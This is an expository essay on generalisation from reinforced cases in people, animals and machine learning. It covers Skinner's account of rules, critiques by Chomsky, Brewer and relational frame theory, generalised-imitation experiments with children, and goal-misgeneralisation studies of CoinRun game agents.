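# How a rule learned from reinforced cases extends to new ones in people, animals and machine learning

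## Reinforcement, rules and the problem of new cases

Generalisation is the carrying over of learned behaviour to situations the learner has not met before. Psychologists study it in children, adults and animals, and machine learning researchers study it in computer models trained on examples or by reward. Many cases seem easy to explain. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of someone who was bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd and is now nervous around other large dogs but at ease with the neighbour's chihuahua. Generalisation is harder to explain when the old and new situations seem to share little except a rule.

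Imitation can extend from reinforced cases to new ones. A teacher claps, taps the table and raises an arm, and each time a small girl copies him, he praises her and gives her a sip of juice. Later he touches his ear, and she touches hers. She keeps copying this movement although nobody ever rewards it, as children did in experiments in the 1960s. It is natural to say that she has learned a rule, "do what he does". One can also say that the rewards strengthened copying, that touching her ear was copying, and that nothing is left to explain. Whether these accounts compete or describe the same fact at two levels depends a good deal on what each side means by its words.

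### What a consequence strengthens

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. A rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more often afterwards. If the rat is well fed and the pellet doesn't make it press more often, the pellet is not reinforcement. A contingency is the arrangement that makes a consequence depend on a behaviour in a given situation. In an early experiment by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, described in his *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), pressing brought a rat food only while a light was on. If the food stops altogether, the rat presses less and less, which psychologists call extinction. A learner's reinforcement history is the whole record of which behaviours brought which consequences.

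A pigeon that has earned grain by pecking a red disc will also peck a pink one, though usually less. This is stimulus generalisation, the textbook form of similarity-based generalisation, in which a learner responds to a new case according to the features it shares with trained cases. It may explain part of the girl's behaviour, since touching an ear looks a little like raising an arm.

Behaviours spread in a similar way. A rat that has earned food by pressing with its left paw will also press with its right. A response class is a set of behaviours that become more or less frequent together when reinforcement follows only some of them, and its members need not look alike. Skinner cites an experiment by Peterson in which a mechanical device brought a duckling closer to its mother when it walked away from her. Getting closer to the mother is reinforcing for ducklings, so the device reinforced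 walking away. But Skinner wrote that "proximity seeking" in general is not a response class unless all its instances vary together under the same influences, which he thought unlikely.

The explanation of the girl's copying has to meet the same demand. Calling it a response class implies a prediction, for example that if the teacher stops rewarding claps and taps, the never-rewarded ear-touching will fade too. Without such a test, saying that she copies because copying is a response class only restates what needs explaining.

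An observer who sees a response reinforced once cannot tell which property of the response, or of the situation, the reinforcer depended on. Skinner says that only a survey of many instances reveals it. The girl is in much the same position. Her rewarded gestures were all copies, but they were also all arm movements made in front of the same teacher. Experimenters therefore use probes, which are test instances that they have not trained and never reinforce, because a reward would turn the probe into another training case. A good probe separates properties that went together in training. Here, the teacher might stamp a foot, or a stranger might make a gesture, to see whether the girl copies it.

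### Behaviour that follows a statement

People do many things correctly the first time because somebody has told them how. Skinner called this rule-governed behaviour, meaning behaviour under the control of a statement of what to do, or of what leads to what. He distinguished it from contingency-shaped behaviour, which is formed by its own consequences. Ruiz, García-Martín and colleagues (2020), in *Development and initial validation of the Generalized Tracking Questionnaire*, illustrate both with a single task. A rat can learn to wait a minute before pressing the lever again, because pressing sooner brings no food. A person can wait the minute from the outset, because the experimenter has said that pressing the P key earns a reward after a minute's wait.

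Skinner compares a baseball outfielder running to catch a fly ball with a ship's commander steering to recover a satellite as it falls back to earth. Both try to be under a falling object when it comes down, and both respond to its position, direction and speed. Past catches and misses have shaped how the outfielder runs, while the commander follows rules derived from the available information. Skinner adds that a commander who had recovered enough satellites might start to depart from those rules, so behaviour that begins by following rules can come to be shaped by its consequences. The reverse can also happen. Blacksmiths had a verse for working the bellows, "Up high, down low, up quick, down slow", which presumably put into words what they had learned from watching the fire. An apprentice could work the bellows properly by reciting the verse, without ever seeing the fire.

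*Follow, Flex, and Flout*, a 2025 paper on rule-following and health, still gives the traditional definition, which is behaviour influenced by verbal stimuli that specify the effects of contingencies, without direct contact with those contingencies. One of its examples is giving up smoking, where the benefits are probably too remote to sustain the effort on their own.

Skinner argued that statements control people's behaviour because people have been reinforced for following statements in the past, though his critics disputed this. If he was right, reinforcement is still part of the explanation for rule-governed behaviour, but it is the earlier reinforcement for following statements.

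### Three things called a rule

In "rule-governed", "rule" means a rule stated in words, either by someone who gives it to the learner or by the learner. The word has at least two other uses, and much of the dispute about new cases comes from shifting between these meanings.

A descriptive rule is a regularity that an observer can use to summarise behaviour, whether or not the learner uses it. For example, a stone falls a distance of ½*gt*² in time *t*. Skinner remarks that this formula governs the people who correctly predict where the stone will be, not the stone itself. People likewise spoke for thousands of years before anyone codified a grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1972) distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. In his example, half of a group of boys speak English by one system of grammatical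 rules and half by another, but they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, though each guides only half of them. Both systems also fit the speech of native speakers without guiding it, because Quine holds that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it.

An internal rule is a mechanism inside the learner that computes the rule's answer for any instance, whether or not the rule can be put into words. A taxi meter has such a mechanism, while a driver who has only memorised the fares for his usual trips does not. Both conform to the same tariff on those trips, so one descriptive rule covers them both, but only the meter can work out the fare to a new address. Quine's division into fitting and guiding has no obvious place for the meter. Much of his dispute with the linguist Noam Chomsky was about this kind of rule, because Chomsky held that speakers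 have rules they cannot state.

When the girl copies a new gesture, the observation supports only the claim that her behaviour follows the rule "do what he does". People go too far when they infer that the rule is therefore in her, and then that she knows it more or less as she would if someone had told her. An internal rule and a stated rule each need evidence of their own. People also make the reverse mistake of concluding that, because she cannot say what rule she is following, there is no rule and the rewards explain everything. A taxi meter works by an internal rule that it cannot state.

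Neuroscientists face the same problem. Taylor and colleagues warn against equating a correct response to a new case with a particular mechanism. The learner may have built a general representation during training, or may retrieve several separate memories during the test, and either can produce the same response. The group set out to decide between these two accounts and ended up largely agreeing that both are probably valid.

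### Rewarding a model

In machine learning the learner is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time, and a training example is one case that the procedure learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already had some training and train it further to reproduce given example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the rewards they earn drive the updates. In their simplest forms the two updates look almost alike:

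Supervised fine-tuning: θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(a\* | s)

Reinforcement learning: θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is the situation, α is the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to answer a in situation s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. In fine-tuning, a\* is an answer that the developers supplied. In reinforcement learning, a is an answer that the model produced and r is its reward. A positive reward makes the answer more probable, and a negative reward makes it less probable.

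This is close to Skinner's account, in which a consequence raises the probability of the behaviour it follows and nobody has to state a rule. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, draw the parallel at several points, such as when they liken a model's settling on a stable way of acting to the formation of a habit. They also argue that reinforcement learning inherited behaviourism's exclusion of internal structure. That seems fair about the reward, which scores only what the model does, but less fair about the model itself, since researchers can inspect every one of its parameters and could never inspect a pigeon's brain that completely.

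The analogy between reward in machine learning and reinforcement in animals fails in ways that matter for new cases. A reward in machine learning is a number that the designers define. It raises probabilities because they built the update to do so, not because it satisfies a need such as hunger. It also has no further effect once training ends. A rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, but this process, called extinction, does not occur in a model whose parameters are frozen, however long its behaviour goes unrewarded.

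Then there is the sharing of parameters. The same θ produces every answer in every situation, so an update to one answer can disturb all the others. To a first approximation, rewarding answer a in situation s changes the log-probability of a different answer a′ in a different situation s′ by

α r ∇ log π(a′ | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s),

that is, by the step size times the reward times the overlap between the two gradients. Where the gradients point the same way, a positive reward for one answer strengthens the other, which is something like a response class. Where they point in opposite ways, it weakens the other. How far a reward spreads therefore depends on how the model encodes the two cases, and that need not match any likeness a person would notice. Eponon and colleagues describe a cost of this arrangement, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated: conventional networks that learn tasks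 in sequence tend to lose the earlier ones, because new learning alters the parameters on which the old depended. Brains reuse their connections too, so the contrast is probably one of degree.

Language models add a complication that laboratory animals do not. Before any fine-tuning or reward, a language model has trained on an enormous amount of text full of stated rules, such as recipes, statutes, grammar books and instructions for card games. If the model handles a new case correctly after a few rewards, the rewards may have taught it the rule, or they may only have brought out one that the text had already supplied. A user can also type a rule into the model's input. The older definitions did not allow for this. Ruiz and colleagues reserve rule-governed behaviour for humans, and Skinner wrote in 1969 that computers merely follow rules. He meant machines that people had programmed with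 the rules, whereas a network trained by reward learns its behaviour.

In machine learning, the closest equivalent of a probe is a test case that developers hold back from training. It may come from the same source as the training data, but an out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in kind, so it can separate properties that always occurred together in training.

### The coin at the right-hand end

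Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a well-known test of this sort in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small game-playing networks far simpler than today's language models. They trained agents, which are models that act in an environment, on the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few routes doesn't help. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and kept running right.

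"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same rewards in training. Surveying many instances, Skinner's remedy for the ambiguity of a single case, could not help here, because more levels cannot separate two properties that always occur together. (Philosophers have raised a more general version of this problem, in which any finite set of cases fits many rules.) *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels also ran past the coin.

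The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, a score that could easily mislead without a baseline for comparison. A baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The paper's explanation for the difference, that the trained agent was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, is plausible. Langosco and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so the sight of it may have had some weak effect on them.

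"Go to the right" was only one rule the agents might have learned. They might instead have been heading for the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. Agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases. The same rewards had produced a different regularity in the "critic", the component of the training method that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

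These are descriptive rules, and the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give of the failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation, stays at that level as well. It applies when the reward in the new environment is low and the agent's path τ satisfies, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

which means that the path is more probable if something is pursuing a goal than if a fixed, unoptimised policy is running. They checked the definition in a small grid world. A path to the place where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. The figure was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The calculation classifies behaviour, and leaves open what mechanism inside the network produces it.

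The rewards also cannot explain why the agent learned "right" rather than "coin", since both rules earned the same reward. Something in the learner must have made the difference, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever regularity is easier. They found a similar preference in a maze game. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line were given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem 89% of the time, though the rewards had never favoured colour over shape.

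In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original failure, spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and its agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

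## What Skinner claimed and what his critics replied

Skinner set out his account of rules in *An operant analysis of problem solving*, a 1966 essay that was reprinted with long notes in his 1969 book and again in 1984 alongside commentaries by other researchers. An operant is behaviour that acts on the world and can be strengthened by its consequences, such as a rat's lever press, unlike a reflex such as blinking. The essay is about how people find the right thing to do when trial and error would be slow, and rules are one of the tools they use.

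### A rule as an object

Suppose a traveller has to find the suitcase with a certain number among many others. If he checks them at random, he will keep returning to cases he has already rejected, but he can avoid this by chalking each case as he checks it. Skinner calls the chalk mark a discriminative stimulus, which is a feature of a situation that controls behaviour because the consequences of that behaviour have depended on it. The light that signalled when pressing would bring the rat food was also a discriminative stimulus, but the traveller makes his own. He keeps making such marks because they help. They also help other people, since a stranger could take over the search once told to skip the marked cases.

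Words can mark things as chalk does, and people can carry them anywhere. "Red apples are sweet" marks red apples as sweet. Someone who has opened a difficult jar can report that he held the base in his left hand and turned the top to the right, and a small change of grammar makes the report an instruction. Skinner thought that proverbs, laws and scientific formulas were all rules of this kind. To him, a rule was literally an object in the environment, ink or sound that some people produce and others respond to, so a person could follow a rule without having it inside him.

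Skinner explained rule-following by its consequences and refused to say that people are simply built to follow rules. A contingency both shapes behaviour and makes it more probable, while a statement of the contingency specifies only what form the behaviour should take, so consequences must make people likely to act on it. "Go west, young man" is advice if moving west will itself be rewarding, and a command if an official will punish those who stay. Skinner argued that people tend to take advice because acting on similar words has had good results before, and that they obey commands because somebody has arranged to punish disobedience.

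The last step of the argument is that behaviour under a rule is never exactly like behaviour shaped by the contingencies. Skinner separates four things, which a city can illustrate: the city itself, where some turnings lead to the station and others don't; the way a resident gets about, shaped by years of arriving and failing to arrive; a map; and the way a visitor gets about by following the map. The resident and the visitor may walk down the same streets, but different things control their steps. Skinner thought that psychologists who credited rats with "cognitive maps", as Edward Tolman did, had in effect put the visitor's map in the resident's head. The two sides would disagree about cases such as a resident finding a new short cut when a street is closed.

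Behavior that follows a rule therefore differs in several ways from behavior shaped by its consequences. A rule usually leaves things out, so a golfer copying his coach swings differently from one who has learned from the flight of the ball. Even when two performances look identical, something else, such as a drug, may affect them differently. The motives also differ. The blacksmith at his bellows should change his stroke if the fire dies down, whereas the apprentice only reciting the verse has no reason to.

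Skinner later used this to argue against the cognitive psychologists. In a supplement to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he says that if rules were already "in the contingencies", it would make no difference whether people learned from the contingencies or from the rule, and plainly it does. This is a good argument against the view that experience and instruction leave people in the same state, but a weaker one against the view that experience, like instruction, leaves an internal rule behind, perhaps a different or less complete one.

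### Stretching the words

The best-known attack on Skinner predates the essay. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) criticized a 1957 book in which Skinner tried to explain speech by stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Chomsky accepted these terms for experiments on rats in a box, where a response is a recorded bar press and a reinforcer is a pellet, but he objected to how Skinner used them outside those experiments.

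In one of Skinner's examples, somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch", and Skinner says that subtle properties of the painting control the remark. Chomsky replied that the person might instead have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could find a controlling property for each of these remarks, but only after hearing it, so he could not have used the property to predict the remark. Chomsky also argued that if every event that reaches a person's senses counts as a stimulus and everything the person does counts as a response, nobody has shown that behaviour is lawful. If only lawfully connected events count, he argued, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what people do no longer qualifies as behaviour.

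A behaviourist explains why a learner treats a new case like an old one by pointing to a property the two cases share. But any two situations share countless properties, so someone who picks the property after seeing the response could have explained the opposite response just as easily.

Chomsky thought the trouble with "reinforcement" was worse. He collected examples from Skinner's book in which a child is reinforced by imitating an aeroplane, an artist by his work's effect on other people, and a writer by readers who may live centuries later. In such cases, he argued, "X is reinforced by Y" means little more than that X wants or likes Y. The basic law also risked being empty. Under that law, an operant grows stronger when a reinforcing stimulus follows it, but a reinforcing stimulus is defined as one that has this effect. Skinner had answered in 1938 that experimenters can find out which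 stimuli strengthen behaviour and which don't. Chomsky accepted this for the laboratory but thought it useless elsewhere, because nobody has sorted the stimuli there. He seems right, since an experimenter can test a food pellet on another rat and another lever, but there is no comparable test for a writer's hope of being read centuries later.

Chomsky also cited evidence that animals learn without any obvious reward. In an experiment by Blodgett, rats explored a maze with no food in it, and when food appeared, their errors fell sharply compared with those of rats that had not explored. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window. Chomsky aimed this evidence mainly at the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger, though he acknowledged that Skinner rejected that theory. Skinner could have called the view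 from the window a reinforcer. Blodgett's result is harder for him to explain, because the rats seem to have learned the layout before there was any food.

In *The Egg Revealed*, the behaviourist Verplanck objected to Skinner's loose vocabulary much as a linguist might. Commenting on the problem-solving essay, he called its central terms "India-rubber concepts" that could be applied to anything, and judged the analysis too vague to be falsifiable. He thought the distinction between the two kinds of behaviour was sound, but that the description of contingency-shaped behaviour seemed to leave out imitation, which consequences might refine but did not shape. Skinner agreed that the essay was not a scientific contribution and replied that he offered it only as an interpretation. That is a fair defence of the essay, but its principles then need support from elsewhere before they can explain a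 particular new case.

### Conditioning or hypothesis testing

William Brewer, a young psychologist at the University of Illinois, attacked the laboratory findings themselves, at least those on adults. Brewer (1972), in *Dear Colleague*, a letter to every member of his department, summarised a long paper that he published as a chapter in 1974. His thesis was that there is no convincing evidence for conditioning in adult human beings. He meant that nothing in the literature showed an automatic, unconscious process, and that even the simplest results required an explanation in terms of awareness and expectancy. On this view an adult in a conditioning experiment is working out what the experimenter wants, or what is about to happen, and acting accordingly. (The letter, Brewer wrote decades later, made his tenure decision "a very close call".)

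Much of the evidence concerned whether people improve before or after they notice what is being rewarded. In the 1950s Joel Greenspoon asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They produced more plurals, and few could say why, which looked like conditioning without awareness. Other psychologists then questioned people more closely. Don Dulany found that some had a wrong but useful theory that they should keep naming things of the same sort. Someone who hears a murmur after "rubies" and goes on to "emeralds" and "diamonds" will produce plenty of plurals without thinking about grammar. Douglas DeNike had people write down their thoughts between blocks of words, and those who discovered the connection began to improve at about the time they wrote it down.

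Experiments with electric shock supported the same conclusion. When a tone has regularly come before a shock, people start to sweat slightly at the tone. This reaction can drop almost at once if the experimenter announces that there will be no more shocks, whereas ordinary extinction would have required repeated tones without shocks.

This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement strengthens behaviour regardless of what the person thinks, but weaker evidence that awareness causes the improvement. If people improve and become aware at about the same time, the awareness may have produced the improvement, or they may have noticed that they were improving and worked out why. There was also some evidence of learning without awareness. Ralph Hefferline and colleagues reported in 1959 that people came to make a thumb twitch too small to see when it switched off an unpleasant noise,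 and that those who had not been told about the connection believed they had no control over the noise.

Skinner could have fitted part of Brewer's case into his own account. He held that people continually comment on the contingencies they meet, and that these comments can then govern what they do. An adult who says to herself "it's the plurals" has stated a rule, so by Skinner's definitions her behaviour from then on is rule-governed. Skinner and Brewer would still have disagreed about an expectation that she never puts into words. Brewer thought it could explain what she does, whereas Skinner called expectancy "a gratuitous and dangerous assumption" when only a history of reinforcement has been observed. Brewer's thesis is about adults, so it leaves open how rats and infants learn.

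### What groups the new case with the old?

A child has learned to look up, turn left and raise her hand when told to. When someone first tells her to touch her elbow, she does. Skinner explains this by saying that she has been praised for following instructions. But she was praised for making particular movements in response to particular words, and touching her elbow was not one of them. Past praise can explain the new movement only if that movement belongs with the old ones, and what they have in common is that each time she did what the words described. If the explanation simply assumes that they all count as "following instructions", it assumes the generalisation it was supposed to explain.

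This is the circularity objection, and Chomsky came close to it when he complained that Skinner never specified how similar two events must be, or in what way, to count as instances of the same operant. In the rat's box, anything that works the switch counts as a bar-press, but there is no such switch to determine which acts count as "doing as one is told".

Behaviourists reply that experiments can identify response classes, just as Skinner said they could identify reinforcers. The test is the same as for the girl's copying. If the child also follows instructions that nobody has praised her for following, and follows them less often once praise for the others stops, then instruction-following is a response class for her. The experimenter has established this without asking her to touch her elbow, so the prediction that she will touch it when told to could be false.

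That removes the circularity, provided somebody has done the experiment. It does not explain why this child forms this class, when a pigeon with a similar record of cues and rewards might learn each cue separately. A behaviourist who aims to predict and control behaviour can reasonably stop there, just as an electrician can use the fact that copper conducts without knowing why. Someone who wants to know what a learner will do in a situation unlike any in the experiment has more reason to look for an explanation, because the experiment shows only which of the tested cases belong to the class.

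Part of the answer is that new instructions contain old pieces. The psychologist David Palmer, in a 2012 foreword to Skinner's book, compares the responses that words already control to an alphabet. A child who can respond to enough small instructions can produce almost any sequence of behaviour when somebody strings the words together, just as a cook can follow a new recipe. Social approval maintains the behaviour at first, and later its results, such as edible pancakes, may maintain it instead. This explains a good deal without appealing to a general rule. It is less clear how it explains responses to "put the cup on the book" and "put the book on the cup", which contain the same pieces. The listener must also respond to the arrangement of the pieces, even with nouns she has never heard in that arrangement before.

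### How can a new sentence control anything?

The British philosopher and psychologist Ullin Place wanted to rescue Skinner's programme, but he thought it had a serious gap. Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior* had not explained how a speaker could get a listener to do something she had never done, or tell her about a contingency she had never met. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior II*, Place (1981) observed that people repeat words all the time but seldom repeat a whole sentence word for word. A discriminative stimulus gets its power from what has happened in its presence, and most sentences have no such past. In a 1988 paper, Place called the distinction between rule-governed and contingency-shaped behaviour arguably the most important contribution of Skinner's career, partly because it suggested how to fill the gap.

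Place's own proposal, in *Behavioural Contingency Semantics and the Analysis of Behaviour* (1983), was that a simple sentence controls behaviour by mapping onto one of the three parts of a contingency (the conditions, the behaviour and the consequences). In the warning "When the oven light goes out, take out the bread, or it will burn", each clause corresponds to one part, and a listener who knows the words can act on it with an oven she has never used. New sentences can work, on this proposal, because control depends on the fit between the sentence and the situation. But the listener has to do much more than the rat did when it responded to the light, and a cognitive psychologist would probably say that Place had described understanding.

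The oven raises a second difficulty. The cook does nothing when she hears the warning, and goes to the oven only when the light goes out, perhaps twenty minutes later. The warning seems to have changed how she responds to the light. Some behaviour analysts therefore proposed classing rules as statements that alter the effects of other stimuli, not as discriminative stimuli. By 1985, how to use the term was enough of a problem that Aaron Brownstein and Richard Shull published a short note offering "a rule for the use of the term". The choice affects what experimenters should look for, because a discriminative stimulus should have its effect while it is present, whereas a rule that alters other stimuli may show its effect only when one of them appears.

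Relational frame theory is the most ambitious of the repairs. Hayes and Brownstein (1985) first presented it comprehensively in *Verbal behavior, equivalence classes, and rules*. Its central idea is that relating one thing to another is itself behaviour that people learn from many examples, and that they can then apply a relation to things that have nothing physical in common. A person who is told that a blue token is worth less than a green one, and a green one less than a red one, will choose the red, although no token has ever bought her anything. She derives the relation between blue and red from the two she was told. Her choice depends on these relations because the colours themselves don't indicate value.

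*Follow, Flex, and Flout* applies the theory to rules. When a trainer says that brisk daily walks will help a client meet her goals, the client relates the word "walk" to actual walking, and connects walking to her goals through an "if … then" relation. Walking then acquires some of the appeal of the goals, which the theory's proponents call a transformation of function. A colleague's invitation to walk at lunchtime, which might have been slightly annoying the day before, is now welcome, even though she has not been rewarded for walking in the meantime.

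The theory also develops Skinner's contrast between command and advice. "Pliance" is following a rule because other people reward compliance, and "tracking" is following it because of the action's own effects. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to eat less sugar. A pliant patient is likely to lapse if nobody will check on her for months, while a tracking patient may carry on because she no longer feels tired in the afternoon. These predictions would be useful if experimenters could tell the two apart beforehand, but a systematic review that the paper quotes found it difficult to determine whether such terms refer to distinct classes of behaviour.

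Relational frame theory partly answers the circularity objection. It connects the child's elbow with her raised hand, since in both cases she is relating words to actions in the same way. It also makes the testable claim that training on enough examples will produce relating where there was none. But "relating" is again a response class, and a very abstract one, so one can still ask what lets a learner extend it to a new pair of things. In his 1989 paper on relational frames, Place accepted that intelligent adults abstract such relations. He suspected that the theory over-intellectualised children, who can pass some of the simpler matching tests well before they can abstract relations.

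### Two levels

Much of the quarrel becomes easier to state with a little notation. Let *h* be a learner's history, *s* the present situation and *b* the behaviour. Skinner was looking for a function

b = f(h, s).

Chomsky pointed out that nobody could object to this, because it merely defines the problem of explaining behaviour from the outside. His complaint was that Skinner expected *f* to be simple. Chomsky thought that it depended on the learner's internal structure, which he described as a product of inborn structure, maturation and past experience. If *i* stands for what the learner is born with, including how it matures, and *m* for the resulting mechanism, then

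m = g(i, h) and b = k(m, s).

Substituting the first into the second gives b = k(g(i, h), s), which is a function of history and situation once *i* is fixed. So a history of reinforcement can explain how the mechanism arose, through *g*, while a rule describes what it does, through *k*. The two explanations are compatible, just as an account of how a factory set a taxi meter is compatible with the tariff the meter now computes. In a trained network, *g* is the training procedure and *m* is the set of parameters it produces. In a 1991 paper on connectionist networks, Place likened the error-correcting rule used to train them to the law of effect, the principle that consequences strengthen or weaken behaviour.

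Skinner would have distrusted *m*. He had argued since 1950 against explaining behaviour by events "at some other level of observation", because he thought such theories made people believe they knew more than they did. Place's *Skinner Re-skinned* (1987) offers a compromise. Causal explanations always have to mention dispositions, such as the brittleness of a glass, so behaviourists have little reason to object to the idea that a learner has them. They can still object to language that implies a stated rule when the learner has only behaviour shaped by contingencies. On this view, we could say that the child is disposed to do what the words describe, but it would be careless to add that she is consulting a rule about it.

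The two-levels view is attractive, but it can reconcile the two sides too easily. If *m* is just whatever the history left behind that now produces the behaviour, it explains as little as "reinforcement" did in Chomsky's examples. It might also be a store of remembered cases that the learner compares with the new one, which would be a mechanism but not an internal rule. To show that there is a rule, researchers have to specify what it computes and find that it gives the same answers as the learner, including the mistakes, in cases the history did not cover. The levels are also not always independent. Two learners with the same history but different inborn structure may treat a new case differently, and the history alone cannot then explain the difference.

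The positions lead to different predictions about experiments. Their defenders did not always state these predictions, so some of the entries below are inferences from the positions.

| Position | A new case | Rewards change, instructions stay | Instructions change, rewards stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skinner | The learner succeeds if the case falls in an established response class or a familiar kind of statement covers it | Contingency-shaped behaviour shifts; rule-governed behaviour may persist while obedience still pays | Rule-governed behaviour shifts if following such instructions has paid; contingency-shaped behaviour need not |
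| Brewer, for adults | The learner does what her current hypothesis implies, even if it is wrong | Little happens until she notices, then she changes quickly | She changes at once if she believes the new instructions |
| Relational frame theory | The learner acts on relations she can derive, including ones nobody taught her | Tracking adjusts to the new results; pliance lasts while somebody rewards compliance | A listener who can relate the words to events changes without new rewards |
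| Two levels, with an internal rule | The learner gives the answer the rule computes, with the same systematic mistakes | If the rewards alter the rule, the change reaches cases that were never rewarded | Behaviour changes only if the mechanism takes instructions into account |

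## Children who imitated without reward

Generalised imitation is psychologists' term for a child's copying of movements that she has never been rewarded for copying. Donald Baer and James Sherman introduced the term in 1964. Paone (2006) lists four conditions for it in *An Examination of Stimulus Generalization in Generalized Imitation*. The child's behaviour must resemble the model's, follow it, depend on the fine detail of what the model did, and never have been reinforced. The third condition rules out a child who waves an arm whenever an adult moves, because she matches some gestures only by luck and also waves when the adult stamps a foot.

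Baer and Sherman worked with preschool children and a puppet voiced by an adult. The adult praised the children for copying the puppet's nods, mouth movements and odd phrases, but never for copying its bar pressing. Some of the children began pressing a bar of their own, and they pressed less when the praise for the other imitations stopped. But preschool children have already spent years copying people, so the experiment could not show where the tendency came from.

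### Three children at mealtimes

Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967), in *The Development of Imitation by Reinforcing Behavioral Similarity to a Model*, looked for children who did not imitate at all. They found three, all with severe intellectual disabilities, and taught them at mealtimes, using the meal as the reward. An experimenter would say "Do this" and raise an arm. At first the child did nothing, so the experimenter lifted the child's arm and gave the child a mouthful of food. Over repeated trials, the experimenter helped less and less until the child raised the arm alone. The experimenter then moved on to another action.

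One girl, Subject 1, was shown 130 actions. The experimenters gave her food for copying 95 of them but never for copying the other 35, which served as probes. They recorded whether she copied each action the first time she saw it, before food could have strengthened that imitation. She copied none of the earliest actions at first sight, but by the end she copied every new one.

So what she had learned extended beyond the actions she had practised. More strangely, she went on copying 80 to 100% of the probes for as long as other imitations earned food. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever only while a light is on gradually stops pressing in the dark. By the same principle, she should have kept copying the 95 rewarded actions and stopped copying the 35 unrewarded ones.

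To check that the food was responsible, the experimenters kept giving it but changed what it depended on. They didn't simply stop the food because a child whose lunch suddenly stops may refuse to cooperate for reasons unconnected with imitation. They went on saying "Do this" and demonstrating actions, but gave food only after the child had gone a set time without imitating, whatever else the child did. Rewarded and never-rewarded imitation both fell, and they recovered together when food again depended on copying.

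The recovery is better evidence than the decline. While food depended on not imitating, copying a probe delayed the next mouthful, and that delay alone could have reduced copying of the probes. When food depended on imitating again, copying a probe still earned nothing, but the children resumed doing it. Paone adds that both kinds of imitation also decline when experimenters simply stop the rewards.

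This is the sort of evidence needed to answer the circularity objection, because the experiment could have shown that imitation wasn't a response class for these children, and it showed that it was. The food still doesn't explain how a child copies an action she has never practised. To copy someone tapping his head, she has to turn the sight of his hand into a movement of her own that she can't see. The food can explain why she tries to copy, but it had never strengthened that movement. Something in her, whether inborn or built up during the earlier training, must connect what she sees with what she does.

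### How far the copying spread

Children who copied almost any movement at these meals still failed at first to copy sounds, so "do what the experimenter does" would have been too broad a summary of their behaviour. The experimenters got round this by including a sound in a series of movements. One of them got up, walked to the middle of the room, said "Ah" and sat down again. Subject 1 copied the walk, then tried faces and noises until a sound was close enough to "Ah" for the experimenter to reward.

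Garcia, Baer and Firestone (1971), in *The Development of Generalized Imitation Within Topographically Determined Boundaries*, set out to find such limits. They trained four children with severe intellectual disabilities, who did not imitate, to copy small movements, large movements and short sounds. Each child started the three kinds at different times, so that the effect of training could be distinguished from general improvement. Throughout the training, the experimenters also presented probes, which were never rewarded, of all three kinds and of long sounds. Every child copied probes, but only of kinds already trained. Speech may be hard for children who barely talk, but that can't explain the whole result, because imitation also failed to spread between small and large movements.

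Paone describes an experiment by Furnell and Thomas in which three children with intellectual disabilities earned rewards for copying simple movements while a large red ball was in view. Two of them also began copying sounds and actions with objects when the ball was there. The experimenters then rewarded copying when the large ball was in view but not when a small one was. In tests with balls of other sizes, the children copied more when the ball was closer in size to the large one. Ordinary similarity-based generalisation therefore governed whether they copied the model's action.

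Rewarding some imitations does not reliably produce others. In *Do Infants Show Generalized Imitation of Gestures?*, Horne and Erjavec (2007) tested children between one and two years old. The children kept copying the gestures they had learned to copy but did not copy new ones.

### Why copy for nothing?

Baer and Sherman proposed that similarity itself becomes rewarding. Food or praise had followed each time a child's action matched the model's, so the match could become a conditioned reinforcer, something that gains value from the rewards it has brought in the past, as money does. On this account, the match itself rewards a child for copying a probe, even when no food or praise follows.

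Gewirtz and Stingle suggested in 1968 that the children might have trouble telling which actions earned a reward. In the usual procedure, the experimenter demonstrates one action at a time, often with one unrewarded action for every two or three rewarded ones, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds. It makes sense for a child who can't keep track of 35 unrewarded actions to copy everything.

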